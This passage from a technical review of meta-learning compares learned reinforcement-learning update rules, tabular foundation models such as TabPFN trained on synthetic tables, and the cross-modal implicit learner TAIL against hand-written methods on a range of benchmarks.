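A designer also has to choose what form the rule will take. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding a rule for the same part of an algorithm. They usually began by evolving a network, trying many small random changes to its weights and moving towards those that produced better agents, but for LPG they used gradients. They then distilled this network by training a second one, of equal or half width, to imitate its outputs. They also searched for a symbolic formula that imitated it. Separately, they had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, propose rules as computer code. They gave it a hand-written algorithm to start from and the score of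 each attempt before it made the next.

LPO and OPEN were trained on either a simulated four-legged ant or four MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games. The tests covered all of these, plus three other robot bodies, pole balancing and Craftax-Classic, a survival game. LPG was trained on grid worlds and transferred to MinAtar. The comparison also included a plain learned optimiser whose eight inputs were all weights, gradients or averages of gradients.

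| What the rule replaces | Best on training environments | Best on other environments |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's penalty (LPO) | Evolved and distilled rules | Language model's rule |
| Optimiser with eight inputs | Language model's rule | Language model's rule |
| OPEN without memory | Evolved and distilled networks | Evolved and distilled networks |
| OPEN with memory | Evolved network | Language model's rule |
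| Whole update (LPG) | Not compared | Distilled networks, by a small margin |

The language model's rules usually transferred well because they stayed close to what people had already written. Its penalty for the ant, when the advantage is positive and ln r is above 0.2, was

A (ln r − 0.2)²

and zero below that point. This is PPO's penalty with a gentler slope. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, it comes to 0.04 instead of 0.3. It scored 0.975 in training, barely above PPO's 0.970, and the model's next two ideas scored 0.941 and 0.630. The best optimiser it proposed for the version of OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam, from which it had started.

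For LPO and for OPEN with memory, the rule with more hand-made structure did worse on the training environments and better on others, which is again the opposite of the claimed trade-off. The evidence for the optimisers is weaker than it looks, because Goldie and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the language model's optimisers separately for each test environment, while the evolved optimisers had no such setting. The researchers also ran each meta-training only once.

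Symbolic formulas worked for LPO, which depends on two quantities, but did poorly with eight inputs and failed with the twenty inputs of OPEN. The formula for OPEN on the ant changed every weight by nearly the same small amount at each step, plus some noise, almost regardless of the gradient. The researchers didn't try to find a formula for LPG because it would have had 380 variables, from 19 inputs over 20 steps.

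The language model also failed on OPEN without memory. It couldn't make good use of the extra inputs, even with a description of each, and many of its proposals produced errors. Current models are much stronger than o3-mini and might do better. The language model also needed a good algorithm to start from. LPG has no obvious one, because its predictions have no set meaning and no hand-written method uses predictions of that kind. Goldie and colleagues recommend language models when the inputs are few and easy to understand, and evolved networks when there are many.

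*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) lets language models rewrite more of the algorithm. They can change the whole update rule, but the policy network and the optimiser stay fixed.

### Rules discovered across many games

How well a learned rule transfers also depends on the environments it trained on. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes a way to choose LPG's grid worlds during training, favouring those where the rule performs worst relative to a reference algorithm. DeepMind's DiscoRL instead trains on a larger number of more complex environments.

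*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the team's article in Nature, describes a system that resembles LPG. A network takes the agent's experience as input and produces targets for its actions and for predictions that have no fixed meaning. Many agents learn at once, each in its own environment, and the system adjusts the learning rule they share to make them all perform better. The first rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. It performed well on two collections of games it hadn't trained on, ProcGen and DMLab-30, whose observations and actions are very different from those in Atari. The researchers then added those two collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban.

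Oh and colleagues report that the rules improved as the training environments became more numerous, diverse and complex, and as the agents gathered more experience. This fits the idea that implicit learners need many varied tasks. But Disco103 was trained on both more games and new kinds of games, so comparing it with Disco57 can't separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their variety.

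Good average performance on new games also doesn't guarantee quick adaptation when a game changes. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) let agents learn Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, and then reversed the effects of the actions. Disco103 led DQN, a hand-written algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action, by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the switch, but this lead came from how long each method kept old data. Both methods train on stored experience, and experience from before the switch is misleading afterwards. When Luo gave the two methods equally large stores, DQN led by 0.090, and when the stores were emptied at the switch, it led by 0.315.

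Results on other changes were mixed. After a similar reversal in a simplified version of Breakout, Disco103 ended with a return of 8.8, compared with about 5.3 for PPO. On two tasks that never reset, Disco103 scored higher than DQN on one (0.94 to 0.77) and lower on the other (0.73 to 0.96).

Discovering such rules takes a lot of experience. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). Gaspard tried to replace the human-designed games with random ones that take little compute. In GREMLIN, one random neural network determines how each game responds to the player's actions. Half of the reward depends on matching the choices of a second random network, and the other half on how a third one scores the resulting state. Gaspard selected sixteen games that a variant of DQN could learn, and trained a rule on them for 225 million steps with DiscoRL's procedure.

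On four random games left out of training, new agents using this rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. Human-designed tasks were much harder. The table gives average returns after four million steps. The Atari agents received the console's memory contents instead of images.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
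| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN outperformed the untrained rule on all six tasks, so what is learned from random games can carry over to other tasks. But it closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, which is hand-written. The results come from a single discovery run, and individual agents varied widely. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored nearly as well as DQN, and the other two scored worse than the untrained rule.

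Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest but learned almost nothing on Breakout, although all the Atari games in the table were among its training games. The agents here were small networks that had far less practice than those DeepMind used and received different inputs. A rule's test conditions can therefore differ from its training conditions in the agent as well as in the game.

GREMLIN's training games were also similar to each other, even though they were randomly generated. All of them lasted 128 steps, offered four actions and gave a reward at every step. In Acrobot, by contrast, an agent has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up momentum before it can reach the goal, and it loses a point at every step until it does. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents had almost never reached the goal, though four out of five could reach it by four million steps. Gaspard proposes comparing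 a fixed set of games with a constant supply of new ones over the same number of steps, which would show whether more random games help or whether the rule needs games of a different kind.

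## Predicting from tables after training on synthetic data

GREMLIN's agents learned from random games but still did worse than a hand-written algorithm on games that people had designed. Transformers trained on random tables have done much better on real tables. Each row of a table might be a loan, and each column a fact about the loan. The task is to predict one column, such as whether the borrower repaid, from the others. The rows with known labels are the support set, and the rest are the query set.

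Good real tables are scarce. For the benchmark in *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) examined 1,128 datasets and kept only 142. Most of the others were duplicates, had no real application behind them or didn't come from a prediction task. TabPFN (tabular prior-data fitted network) avoids this shortage by training on tables generated by a program.

TabPFN is probably the most widely used algorithm-implicit learner outside language models. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), the developers' report on the newest version, mentions hundreds of published applications and millions of downloads. The software company SAP completed its purchase of the developer, Prior Labs, in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots*) and began offering TabPFN-3.5 to its business customers in September (SAP, 2026).

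### How to invent a table

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in Nature, describe a program that makes up a system of causes and effects and then takes a table from it. The program first chooses the size and difficulty of the table. It then draws a random graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow an influence, with no loops:

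zᵢ = fᵢ(causes of node i, noise)

For each row, the program feeds random numbers into the nodes that have no causes and calculates the others. The functions f are also random. Some are small neural networks, some are decision trees, and some sort values into categories. The program then picks a few nodes as columns and one as the label, and leaves out the rest. Finally, it makes the table messier by distorting scales, rounding numbers or deleting values.

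Suppose A influences both B and C, and the program picks B as a column and C as the label and leaves A out of the table. B has no effect on C, but it helps to predict C because both depend on A.

During meta-training, the transformer receives tables with some labels hidden and learns to predict those labels. Hollmann and colleagues trained it on about 100 million synthetic tables, which took two weeks on eight GPUs. Given a real table, the transformer reads the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights.

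The network also has some built-in structure. Its attention layers alternate between comparing the cells in a row and comparing the cells in a column, which makes its method independent of the order of rows and columns.

### Why the predictions are roughly Bayesian

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced the general method under the name "prior-data fitted networks". Nobody has to write the prior as a formula, because the table generator defines it by how often it produces each kind of table. The training loss is

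average over generated tables of −log q(y | x, S)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the true label y of a query row x, after reading the support set S. This average is lowest when q equals the Bayesian prediction

p(y | x, S) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) p(t | S)

The sum runs over every process t that the generator can produce, weighted by how probable it is once the support set is known. (For a continuous range of processes, the sum becomes an integral.)

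Suppose a generator makes only two kinds of table. In 80% of the tables, people with high incomes tend to repay their loans, and in the other 20%, older people do. Each rule is right 90% of the time. In 1,000 tables whose first row is a young person with a high income, that person fails to repay in 80 of the 800 income tables and 180 of the 200 age tables, or 260 in all. Among those 260, a second young person with a high income repays in 72 of the income tables and 18 of the age tables, which is 90 out of 260, or 35%. A network trained on enough of these tables will predict a probability close to 35% because that prediction minimises its loss, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

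A real network only approximates this ideal. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* reports good approximations for Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks in a small fraction of the time that the usual methods take. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to estimating a model's hidden quantities, with results similar in quality to those of standard methods. But *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the approximation gets harder as the numbers of dimensions and task types grow.

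Even a perfect Bayesian prediction depends on the prior. If repayment in a real table depended on the number of children, the network in the example would still predict it from income or age, much as the task-bound estimator kept to the slopes in its training tasks.

### Assumptions in the generator

TabPFN is algorithm-implicit because nobody wrote its steps from support set to prediction. But its designers built into the data generator many of the choices that a statistician makes when picking a method. Including decision trees among the functions favours rules with sharp thresholds. Leaving some columns unconnected to the label trains the network to ignore useless columns, and deleting values trains it to handle missing ones. GPICL's random projections also put an assumption into the data, though a much simpler one.

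Woerner and colleagues' statement that implicit methods make no assumptions about the learning algorithm is therefore only partly true here. The network learns its bias from training tasks, but people wrote the program that generates all of those tasks and can revise it. For TabPFN-3.5, Jäger and colleagues adjusted this program to produce more realistic wide tables, columns with very many categories, and tables whose query rows come from a different group than the support rows.

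### Three seconds against four hours

For about 20 years, the usual choice for tables was gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds 40,000, and gives the same prediction to all rows with the same answers. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the sum so far:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν hₘ(x)

Here hₘ is the new tree and ν is a small step size. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular versions. They are algorithm-explicit and learn nothing from other tables.

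Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with these and other methods on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets, none with more than 10,000 rows, 500 columns or ten classes. The table shows average scores, scaled so that the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Learner | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| CatBoost, tuned for up to 4 hours | 0.822 | 0.875 |
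| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| TabPFN, tuned for up to 4 hours | 0.952 | 0.968 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and 4.8 seconds per regression dataset, not counting its two weeks of meta-training. With half the rows, it performed as well as the next best method with all of them.

The scale can make small differences look large. If all the methods scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on some dataset, a gap of 0.1 in the table would correspond to a real gap of 0.002. TabPFN was slow at single predictions. With 10,000 support rows and ten columns, it took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. Hollmann and colleagues expected boosted trees to do better on larger tables and on regression with very jagged functions.

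### TabPFN-3.5 and its rivals

The recommended limits have since risen a good deal. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, accepts up to a million rows and 2,000 columns, and TabPFN-3.5, released in September, raises the column limit to 6,000. Several large companies now have competing models. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) announced Google's model in June, NVIDIA (2026) followed with Kumo Tabular in September, and Amazon has Mitra-v2.

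The usual benchmark is TabArena, which has 51 datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, restricted it to small and medium-sized tables whose training and test rows come from the same pool. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess. If one method is d points ahead of another, its expected chance of winning a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The next table shows Jäger and colleagues' TabArena results alongside those from an outside test on 19 datasets, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, updated in October 2026. The two Elo scales are separate, so scores can be compared only within a column. The tree methods in the TabArena column are tuned ensembles.

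| Learner | TabArena | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | not included | 1503 |
| Kumo Tabular | not included | 1438 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1363 |
| TabFM | 1780 | 1325 |
| EXAONE-Tabular | 1747 | not included |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 961 |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 1022 |
| LightGBM | 1404 | 673 |
| CatBoost | 1394 | 660 |
| XGBoost | 1352 | 527 |

On TabArena, TabPFN-3.5's lead of 462 points over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons. A slower version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, whose workings Prior Labs keeps secret, scored 1910 points. In the outside test, every transformer in the table beat every boosted-tree model. But XGBoost also finished behind plain logistic regression in that test, which may mean the trees had little tuning.

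It is less clear which transformer is best. *LimiX-2* (2026) reports a TabArena score of 1963 but compares the model with TabPFN-3, not TabPFN-3.5. LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5 can be compared indirectly, because both developers' reports include TabFM+, an enhanced version of TabFM. LimiX-2 beat it by 147 points, TabPFN-3.5 by 43 and the Thinking version by 87. Together with Kalelioğlu's results, this suggests that LimiX-2 is the most accurate on ordinary tables. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reports that a wider mix of synthetic data made Amazon's model first among single models on TabArena, but it scored 977 in Kalelioğlu's test, well behind LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5.

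TabFM handles at most ten classes and takes about ten times as long as TabPFN-3.5. It ran out of memory on two datasets with no more than 100,000 rows, using a 96-gigabyte graphics processor. TabPFN-3.5 takes about 0.44 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, compared with 0.02 seconds for CatBoost with default settings.

These results support one reading of Woerner and colleagues' claim. Every real table differs from the synthetic training tables, yet the implicit learners were still more accurate on real tables than the explicit ones. But boosted trees have no training tasks, so task shift can't explain their lower accuracy. The developers have also worked to make the synthetic tables resemble real ones. One of Jäger and colleagues' comparisons leaves out 26 datasets because researchers had used them while developing TabPFN's second version and TabICLv2. TabPFN-3.5 still came first on the other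 274.

### Large tables, new hospitals and later years

TabArena's random splits make prediction easier than it often is in practice. A hospital may want predictions from a model whose support set comes entirely from other hospitals, and a bank has to predict next year's fraud from last year's. In both cases, the support set and the query set differ within a single task. That isn't task shift in itself, but such a task is unfamiliar to a transformer trained only on synthetic tables in which both sets came from the same process.

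Purucker and colleagues built their benchmark, BeyondArena, to include such cases. They compared three transformers, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight traditional methods. A transformer was clearly best on half of the 142 datasets, and on another 20% the best transformer tied with the best traditional method. The traditional methods clearly won on the other 42, which were mostly large or wide tables, tables with columns containing many categories, and tables split by group or time.

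Several of these features often occur together. For example, 57% of the datasets split by time had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. When Purucker and colleagues separated the effects statistically, only having more than 100,000 rows and having query rows from new groups remained significant. The poor results on later data, wide tables and columns with many categories may therefore come mainly from the number of rows.

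In Jäger and colleagues' TabArena results, TabPFN-3.5 led the best boosted trees by 424 points on tables with up to 10,000 training rows and by 693 on tables with 10,000 to 100,000, so larger tables don't always favour trees. Above about 128,000 rows, the running time of TabPFN-3.5 roughly quadruples each time the number of rows doubles.

Drift over time is also a problem for trees. Suppose a price rises by 10 each year, from 100 in year 0 to 190 in year 9, and the only column is the year. Every threshold a tree can learn lies between two years in the training data, so year 10 always falls on the same side as year 9. The tree therefore predicts the same price for both, however many rows it is trained on, while a straight line would give 200. The tree's built-in assumption is a liability here. TabPFN can learn to continue a trend if its synthetic tables contain trends, but because of its symmetry,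 it can't distinguish old rows from new ones unless a column contains the date.

Jäger and colleagues report that TabPFN-3.5 has closed much of the gap on BeyondArena. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best traditional methods at predicting for new groups and later periods. When the larger tables are included, tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on both kinds of prediction, and they also lead on large tables generally. These networks are algorithm-explicit because they train on each table by gradient descent.

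Part of the improvement on new groups came from a change in the test. BeyondArena had hidden the group labels from all models in one type of grouped task, but the traditional methods could still benefit from the groups because their tuning used validation data from held-out groups. When Jäger and colleagues gave TabPFN-3.5 the group label as a column, it rose from sixth place to first on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. They had also enlarged the network and changed how it encodes numbers, so it is unclear how much the new synthetic tables contributed.

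Prior Labs also released special versions of TabPFN-3 for data unlike the support set. Prior Labs explains in *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows* that these versions have the same weights as the standard one and differ only in the hand-written preprocessing of the columns.

### Real tables and outside tests

There is little evidence on whether further training on real tables helps. Hollmann and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on sine curves, where it improved predictions on other sine curves, especially when the two sets were alike. Purucker and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning. In a mid-2026 snapshot of TabArena in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the top four single models include RealTabPFN-2.5, which had extra training on real tables, and TabPFN-3, which trained only on synthetic ones. The two models come from different generations, so the ranking can't isolate the effect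 of real data.

On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, TabPFN-3.5 slightly outperformed an earlier version specialised for time series, even though it had no special training on such data. It came sixth overall, behind models built for forecasting, such as TimesFM-3.

Outside tests matter because the main benchmarks are not fully independent of the developers. Purucker and colleagues disclose that at least two of TabArena's four maintainers work at Prior Labs, and that another helped to create TabICLv2. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that transformers trained across many tables did best as a group. Boosted trees and tuned neural networks were close behind, and often did better when time or computing resources were limited. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues,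 2026) found no advantage for the newer models in the clinical predictions it tested.

*Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) tested TabFM on predicting changes in companies' earnings in the following year. TabFM was more accurate than several tree-based models and a fine-tuned language model, although some of the tree-based models were faster. This is a single task, but it involves predicting the future from the past. Training on synthetic data has the further advantage that TabFM can't have memorised the companies' actual results.

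The same separation from real data is a drawback when a table has very few rows. A doctor who sees a column called "smoker" knows something about its likely effect before seeing any patient data. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* notes that TabPFN lacks such knowledge, which is crucial when there are only tens or hundreds of examples.

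## A transformer trained on images and tested on text and sound

TabPFN needs its data as a table, but a pretrained network can turn almost any input into a row of numbers. Woerner and colleagues used this in TAIL ("transformer-based algorithm-implicit learner"), the transformer they built to accompany their distinction between explicit and implicit meta-learning. They trained it only on image tasks, then tested it on unfamiliar images, film reviews and music. They also ran three older implicit learners and two explicit ones on many of the same tests, so their results can be used to check their own claim.

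### From any input to one sequence

TAIL has separate pretrained encoders for images, text and sound, which turn each input into a list of features. Their weights never change.

The encoders produce lists of different lengths, so the program scatters each list over random positions in a longer one and fills the gaps with zeros. For example, it might move the features (2, 7, 4) to positions 4, 1 and 5 of a list of five, which gives (7, 0, 0, 2, 4). The program uses the same positions for every input in a task and picks new ones for the next task. Scattering preserves the distances between inputs exactly, whereas GPICL's random matrices preserve them only roughly.

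TAIL represents labels with a dictionary of 100 learned codes. A five-class task uses five of them, drawn at random, so each code appears in about 5% of the training tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, each code would be trained about 500 times. TAIL can therefore attempt a task with 100 classes even if it never trained on more than five at a time.

The program joins the features to the label codes, marks each query as unlabelled, and sends the sequence through a transformer with 16 layers and about 300 million weights. Every item in the sequence can attend to every other. A final layer scores the codes in use, and the program converts the highest-scoring code back into its label.

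TAIL processes all the queries together, which saves a lot of computation. Suppose a task has 100 classes, with one example and ten queries per class. A learner that takes one query at a time processes 1,000 sequences of 101 items, while TAIL processes one sequence of 1,100. Woerner and colleagues found it infeasible to train GPICL and CAML on tasks with 20 or more classes. But unless the program blocks attention between queries, TAIL can also use information from the unlabelled queries, which the explicit learners in the comparison don't use.

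TAIL's closest predecessor is CAML, which Fifty, Duan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*. It also passes images through a frozen encoder and then through a transformer that ignores the order of the examples. Its label codes are fixed vectors of equal length that point as far away from each other as possible, so every pair of labels is equally similar. With three classes, the vectors would be 120 degrees apart. But CAML can't take features of a different length or handle more classes than it has trained with.

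Fifty and colleagues give an example of what a learned procedure can do that a fixed distance rule can't. The same five pictures can be sorted by the object they show or by artistic medium. CAML matched a query picture of a tower by object and one of a piece of embroidery by medium. In the encoder's features, the embroidery was closest to an oil painting, so the explicit methods that relied on those features misclassified it.

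### What "practical universality" requires

Woerner and colleagues set out a standard for a learner that works on almost any kind of task. It uses the learning curve of an algorithm A, which is the average gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss:

α(n) = average over support sets S of n examples of (expected loss of A(S) − lowest possible expected loss)

A is a valid learning algorithm for a task if α never rises as n grows and falls below any positive number given enough examples. A is practically universal if it is valid for every task in a collection that includes kinds of inputs or labels absent from meta-training.

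TAIL provably has several symmetries. Reordering the support set doesn't change its prediction, renaming the labels renames the predictions in the same way, and shuffling the encoder's features has no effect. The last two symmetries hold for the probabilities of the predictions, since TAIL draws label codes and positions at random. Every label code and every position also provably gets its share of training.

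These symmetries do not show that TAIL is a valid learning algorithm. A program that ignores the support set and picks a label at random has them too, and its accuracy does not improve as the support set grows.

Woerner and colleagues go further and argue that TAIL's expected loss depends only on how good the encoder's features are, whatever kind of data they come from. Their proof wrongly assumes that a transformer that treats all positions alike must rely only on relationships such as distances and angles. Shuffling a list of numbers also leaves the sum of their cubes unchanged, but distances and angles don't determine that sum. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, but the cubes of their entries add up to 91 and 125. A transformer could learn to rely on such a quantity in image features and then make errors on text.

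The frozen encoder also limits TAIL. If the encoder gives healthy and diseased tissue the same features, no number of examples will bring the loss down to the lowest possible level, so TAIL can't be valid for every task. The main tests used one and five examples per class, and accuracy was higher with five on every dataset. This fits the standard but covers only two points on each learning curve.

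### Blood cells, paintings and X-rays

The meta-training data came from ImageNet, Meta-Album and MedIMeta. *A comprehensive and easy-to-use multi-domain multi-task medical imaging meta-dataset* (Woerner, Jaques and Baumgartner, 2024) describes MedIMeta, a collection of 19 medical image datasets. SNAIL, GPICL and CAML trained on the same tasks as TAIL. The two explicit learners, a linear probe and a prototype head, had no meta-training. The linear probe trains a linear classifier on the features of each new support set, and the prototype head applies the class-average rule of a prototypical network to the same features. All six learners used the same frozen image encoder.

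The table shows accuracy in percent with five examples per class. Guessing would score 20 on most of these tasks and 25 on the retinal scans, which have only four classes.

| Learner | Aircraft | Birds | Blood cells | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.1 | 95.2 | 68.4 | 49.6 | 25.1 | 66.2 |
| Prototype head | 92.1 | 95.3 | 69.8 | 49.4 | 25.0 | 66.1 |
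| SNAIL | 90.2 | 95.6 | 71.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 57.5 |
| GPICL | 90.8 | 96.0 | 53.3 | 41.6 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| CAML | 93.1 | 97.6 | 80.2 | 46.5 | 23.3 | 58.7 |
| TAIL | 95.0 | 98.5 | 85.0 | 50.6 | 23.7 | 63.0 |

TAIL did best on four of these six datasets. It also did best on three others, two of wild species and one that mixes photographs with paintings. It did worse than both explicit learners on paintings and chest X-rays, though no method did well on the X-rays.

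Its largest lead was on blood cells, but its training data may have included similar images. The blood cells come from MedIMeta, which has a second dataset of white blood cells, from leukaemia patients and healthy people. Woerner and colleagues say they excluded medical classes that overlap in meaning with the training data, but it is unclear whether they left this second dataset out of the training data altogether. If it was included, TAIL and CAML could have learned something about cells under a microscope that the explicit learners could not have learned.

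### How much accuracy the shift costs

The next table averages the five-shot results over the four familiar datasets and the nine unfamiliar ones.

| Learner | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.1 | 72.2 | 19.9 |
| Prototype head | 92.1 | 72.2 | 19.9 |
| SNAIL | 93.2 | 69.6 | 23.6 |
| GPICL | 94.1 | 67.9 | 26.2 |
| CAML | 94.2 | 73.2 | 21.0 |
| TAIL | 95.7 | 75.8 | 19.9 |

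The linear probe and the prototype head lost 19.9 points, mostly because the unfamiliar datasets are harder with this encoder. A mismatch with the training tasks can't explain the loss, since neither method learned anything from those tasks. TAIL lost the same amount, and the three older implicit learners lost more. With one example per class, the explicit learners lost 20 to 21 points, while TAIL, SNAIL and CAML lost about 23 and GPICL lost 31.

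These results contradict the claim if "liabilities" means that explicit learners lose more accuracy under shift, but TAIL's results support it if the word means only that explicit learners are less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. TAIL led by about 3.6 points with five examples and by 9 to 10 points with one. Its five-shot scores on two of the familiar datasets were around 99%, which left little room for a larger lead there. Both datasets are subsets of ImageNet, which was part of the training data.

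Results from the older implicit learners give less support even to this second reading. On familiar photographs, with one or five examples, SNAIL, GPICL and CAML beat both explicit learners in 21 of 24 comparisons. On unfamiliar images, they did so in 27 of 54. They won all 18 comparisons on the three datasets of birds and other wild species, whose images look much like ImageNet photographs, but only 9 of 36 on the other six datasets.

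### Film reviews and music

Only four of the learners could take features from a different kind of encoder. Woerner and colleagues tested these four on judging whether a film review is favourable, where guessing scores 50%, and on identifying music genres, where guessing scores 20%.

| Learner | Reviews, 5 examples | Reviews, 1 example | Music, 5 examples | Music, 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
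| Linear probe | 89.3 | 85.3 | 38.0 | 29.6 |
| Prototype head | 88.9 | 83.9 | 54.7 | 39.1 |
| GPICL | 50.9 | 50.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| TAIL | 89.6 | 84.9 | 55.3 | 40.6 |

TAIL's procedure works on features from encoders it never trained with, while GPICL's doesn't. But TAIL's advantage over the explicit learners nearly disappeared on text and sound. On reviews, it was 0.3 points ahead of the linear probe with five examples per class and 0.4 behind with one, both within the margin of error. On music, it led the prototype head by 0.6 and 1.5 points. It had led by 9 or 10 points on unfamiliar images with one example per class, so much of what it learned in meta-training seems to be specific to image features.

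In their lay summary, Woerner and colleagues say that existing approaches work only when a new task closely resembles the training tasks. This fairly describes GPICL in this test, but the prototype head did nearly as well as TAIL on text and sound without any meta-training.

Adding text tasks to the meta-training data raised accuracy on reviews by only 0.5 points with five examples and 1.0 with one. The researchers think the gain was small because TAIL already generalised well to text. The small gain could also mean that the text encoder's features limit how well any learner can do.

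### A hundred classes and a weaker encoder

TAIL was trained on tasks with at most five classes. Woerner and colleagues tested it on tasks with increasing numbers of classes, giving it one example of each class. It did better than the linear probe and the prototype head until about 70 classes, when both began to do better than TAIL. The prototype head compares class averages, a rule that works the same way for any number of classes. TAIL had to learn how to compare classes from small tasks, and what it learned worked less well on large ones.

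A version of TAIL trained on tasks with up to 50 classes stayed ahead on tasks with up to 100. This is consistent with the claim that implicit learners need diverse training tasks. SymLA showed a similar pattern on slot machines, where training on only two arms transferred badly to machines with more arms.

In another test, Woerner and colleagues replaced the image encoder with a much weaker 18-layer network, without retraining TAIL. TAIL still had the highest average accuracy, which is good evidence that its procedure isn't tied to one encoder. They add that its lead was larger with the weaker encoder, but this was true only against the linear probe. The table shows TAIL's average lead in percentage points.

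| Test | Over the probe, original encoder | Over the probe, weaker encoder | Over the prototype head, original encoder | Over the prototype head, weaker encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 5 examples | 3.6 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Familiar, 1 example | 11.7 | 22.4 | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| Unfamiliar, 5 examples | 3.6 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Unfamiliar, 1 example | 9.1 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 6.8 |

TAIL's lead over the prototype head shrank in all four tests. The probe was about as accurate as the prototype head with the original encoder but much less accurate with the weaker one, as it was on music. Perhaps the probe's training settings suited only the original image features.

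### The missing comparisons

These experiments don't measure the trade-off that Woerner and colleagues describe. They never varied the number of training tasks, so they don't show what happens when training tasks are scarce. The claim about shift concerns explicit methods whose assumptions suit the training tasks but fail on the target tasks. The explicit learners in the comparison had no training tasks, and they didn't include MAML, one of the paper's own examples of an explicit method.

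A version of MAML that can handle different numbers of classes was available. Woerner, Jaques and Baumgartner used it in the MedIMeta paper, giving each class its own output layer that starts at zero. They trained it on medical tasks and tested it on kinds of medical image it hadn't trained on, with five examples per class. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random image that belongs to a class above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. On blood cells, MAML scored 83.7%, while plain fine-tuning from ImageNet weights scored 89.6% with the same 18-layer network.

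Ordinary pretraining on the same medical tasks, followed by fine-tuning, scored 85.0%, also below plain fine-tuning. Training on those tasks made the starting weights worse with either method, which suggests that the failure under shift came from a learned bias rather than from MAML's explicit, hand-written rule.

Fifty and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison by training explicit and implicit learners on the same image tasks, starting from the same pretrained encoder. One of the explicit learners, MetaQDA, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and learns from the training tasks what such distributions tend to look like. The table shows some of the five-shot results in percent.

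| Learner | miniImageNet | Aircraft | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, trained encoder | 97.1 | 52.5 | 25.3 |
| Prototypical network, frozen encoder | 96.0 | 82.0 | 25.8 |
| MetaQDA, frozen encoder | 97.4 | 83.0 | 27.0 |
| SNAIL, frozen encoder | 98.1 | 35.8 | 20.0 |
| GPICL, frozen encoder | 98.2 | 61.8 | 20.9 |
| CAML, frozen encoder | 98.6 | 79.1 | 22.2 |

The implicit learners did slightly better on miniImageNet, whose classes come from ImageNet, part of the training data. MetaQDA, the explicit method, did better than all three on aircraft and chest X-rays, where the shift was larger. However, these are two of CAML's weakest datasets. CAML had the highest accuracy in 14 of 22 tests overall, including some on unfamiliar kinds of images, and a stronger encoder raised its aircraft score to 92.1%.

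An explicit method can fail because of what its encoder learns. When the prototypical network's encoder was updated during meta-training, accuracy rose by about one point on miniImageNet but fell by almost 30 points on aircraft. Both versions used the same class-average rule, so the change in the encoder caused the drop.

### Symmetries in an implicit learner

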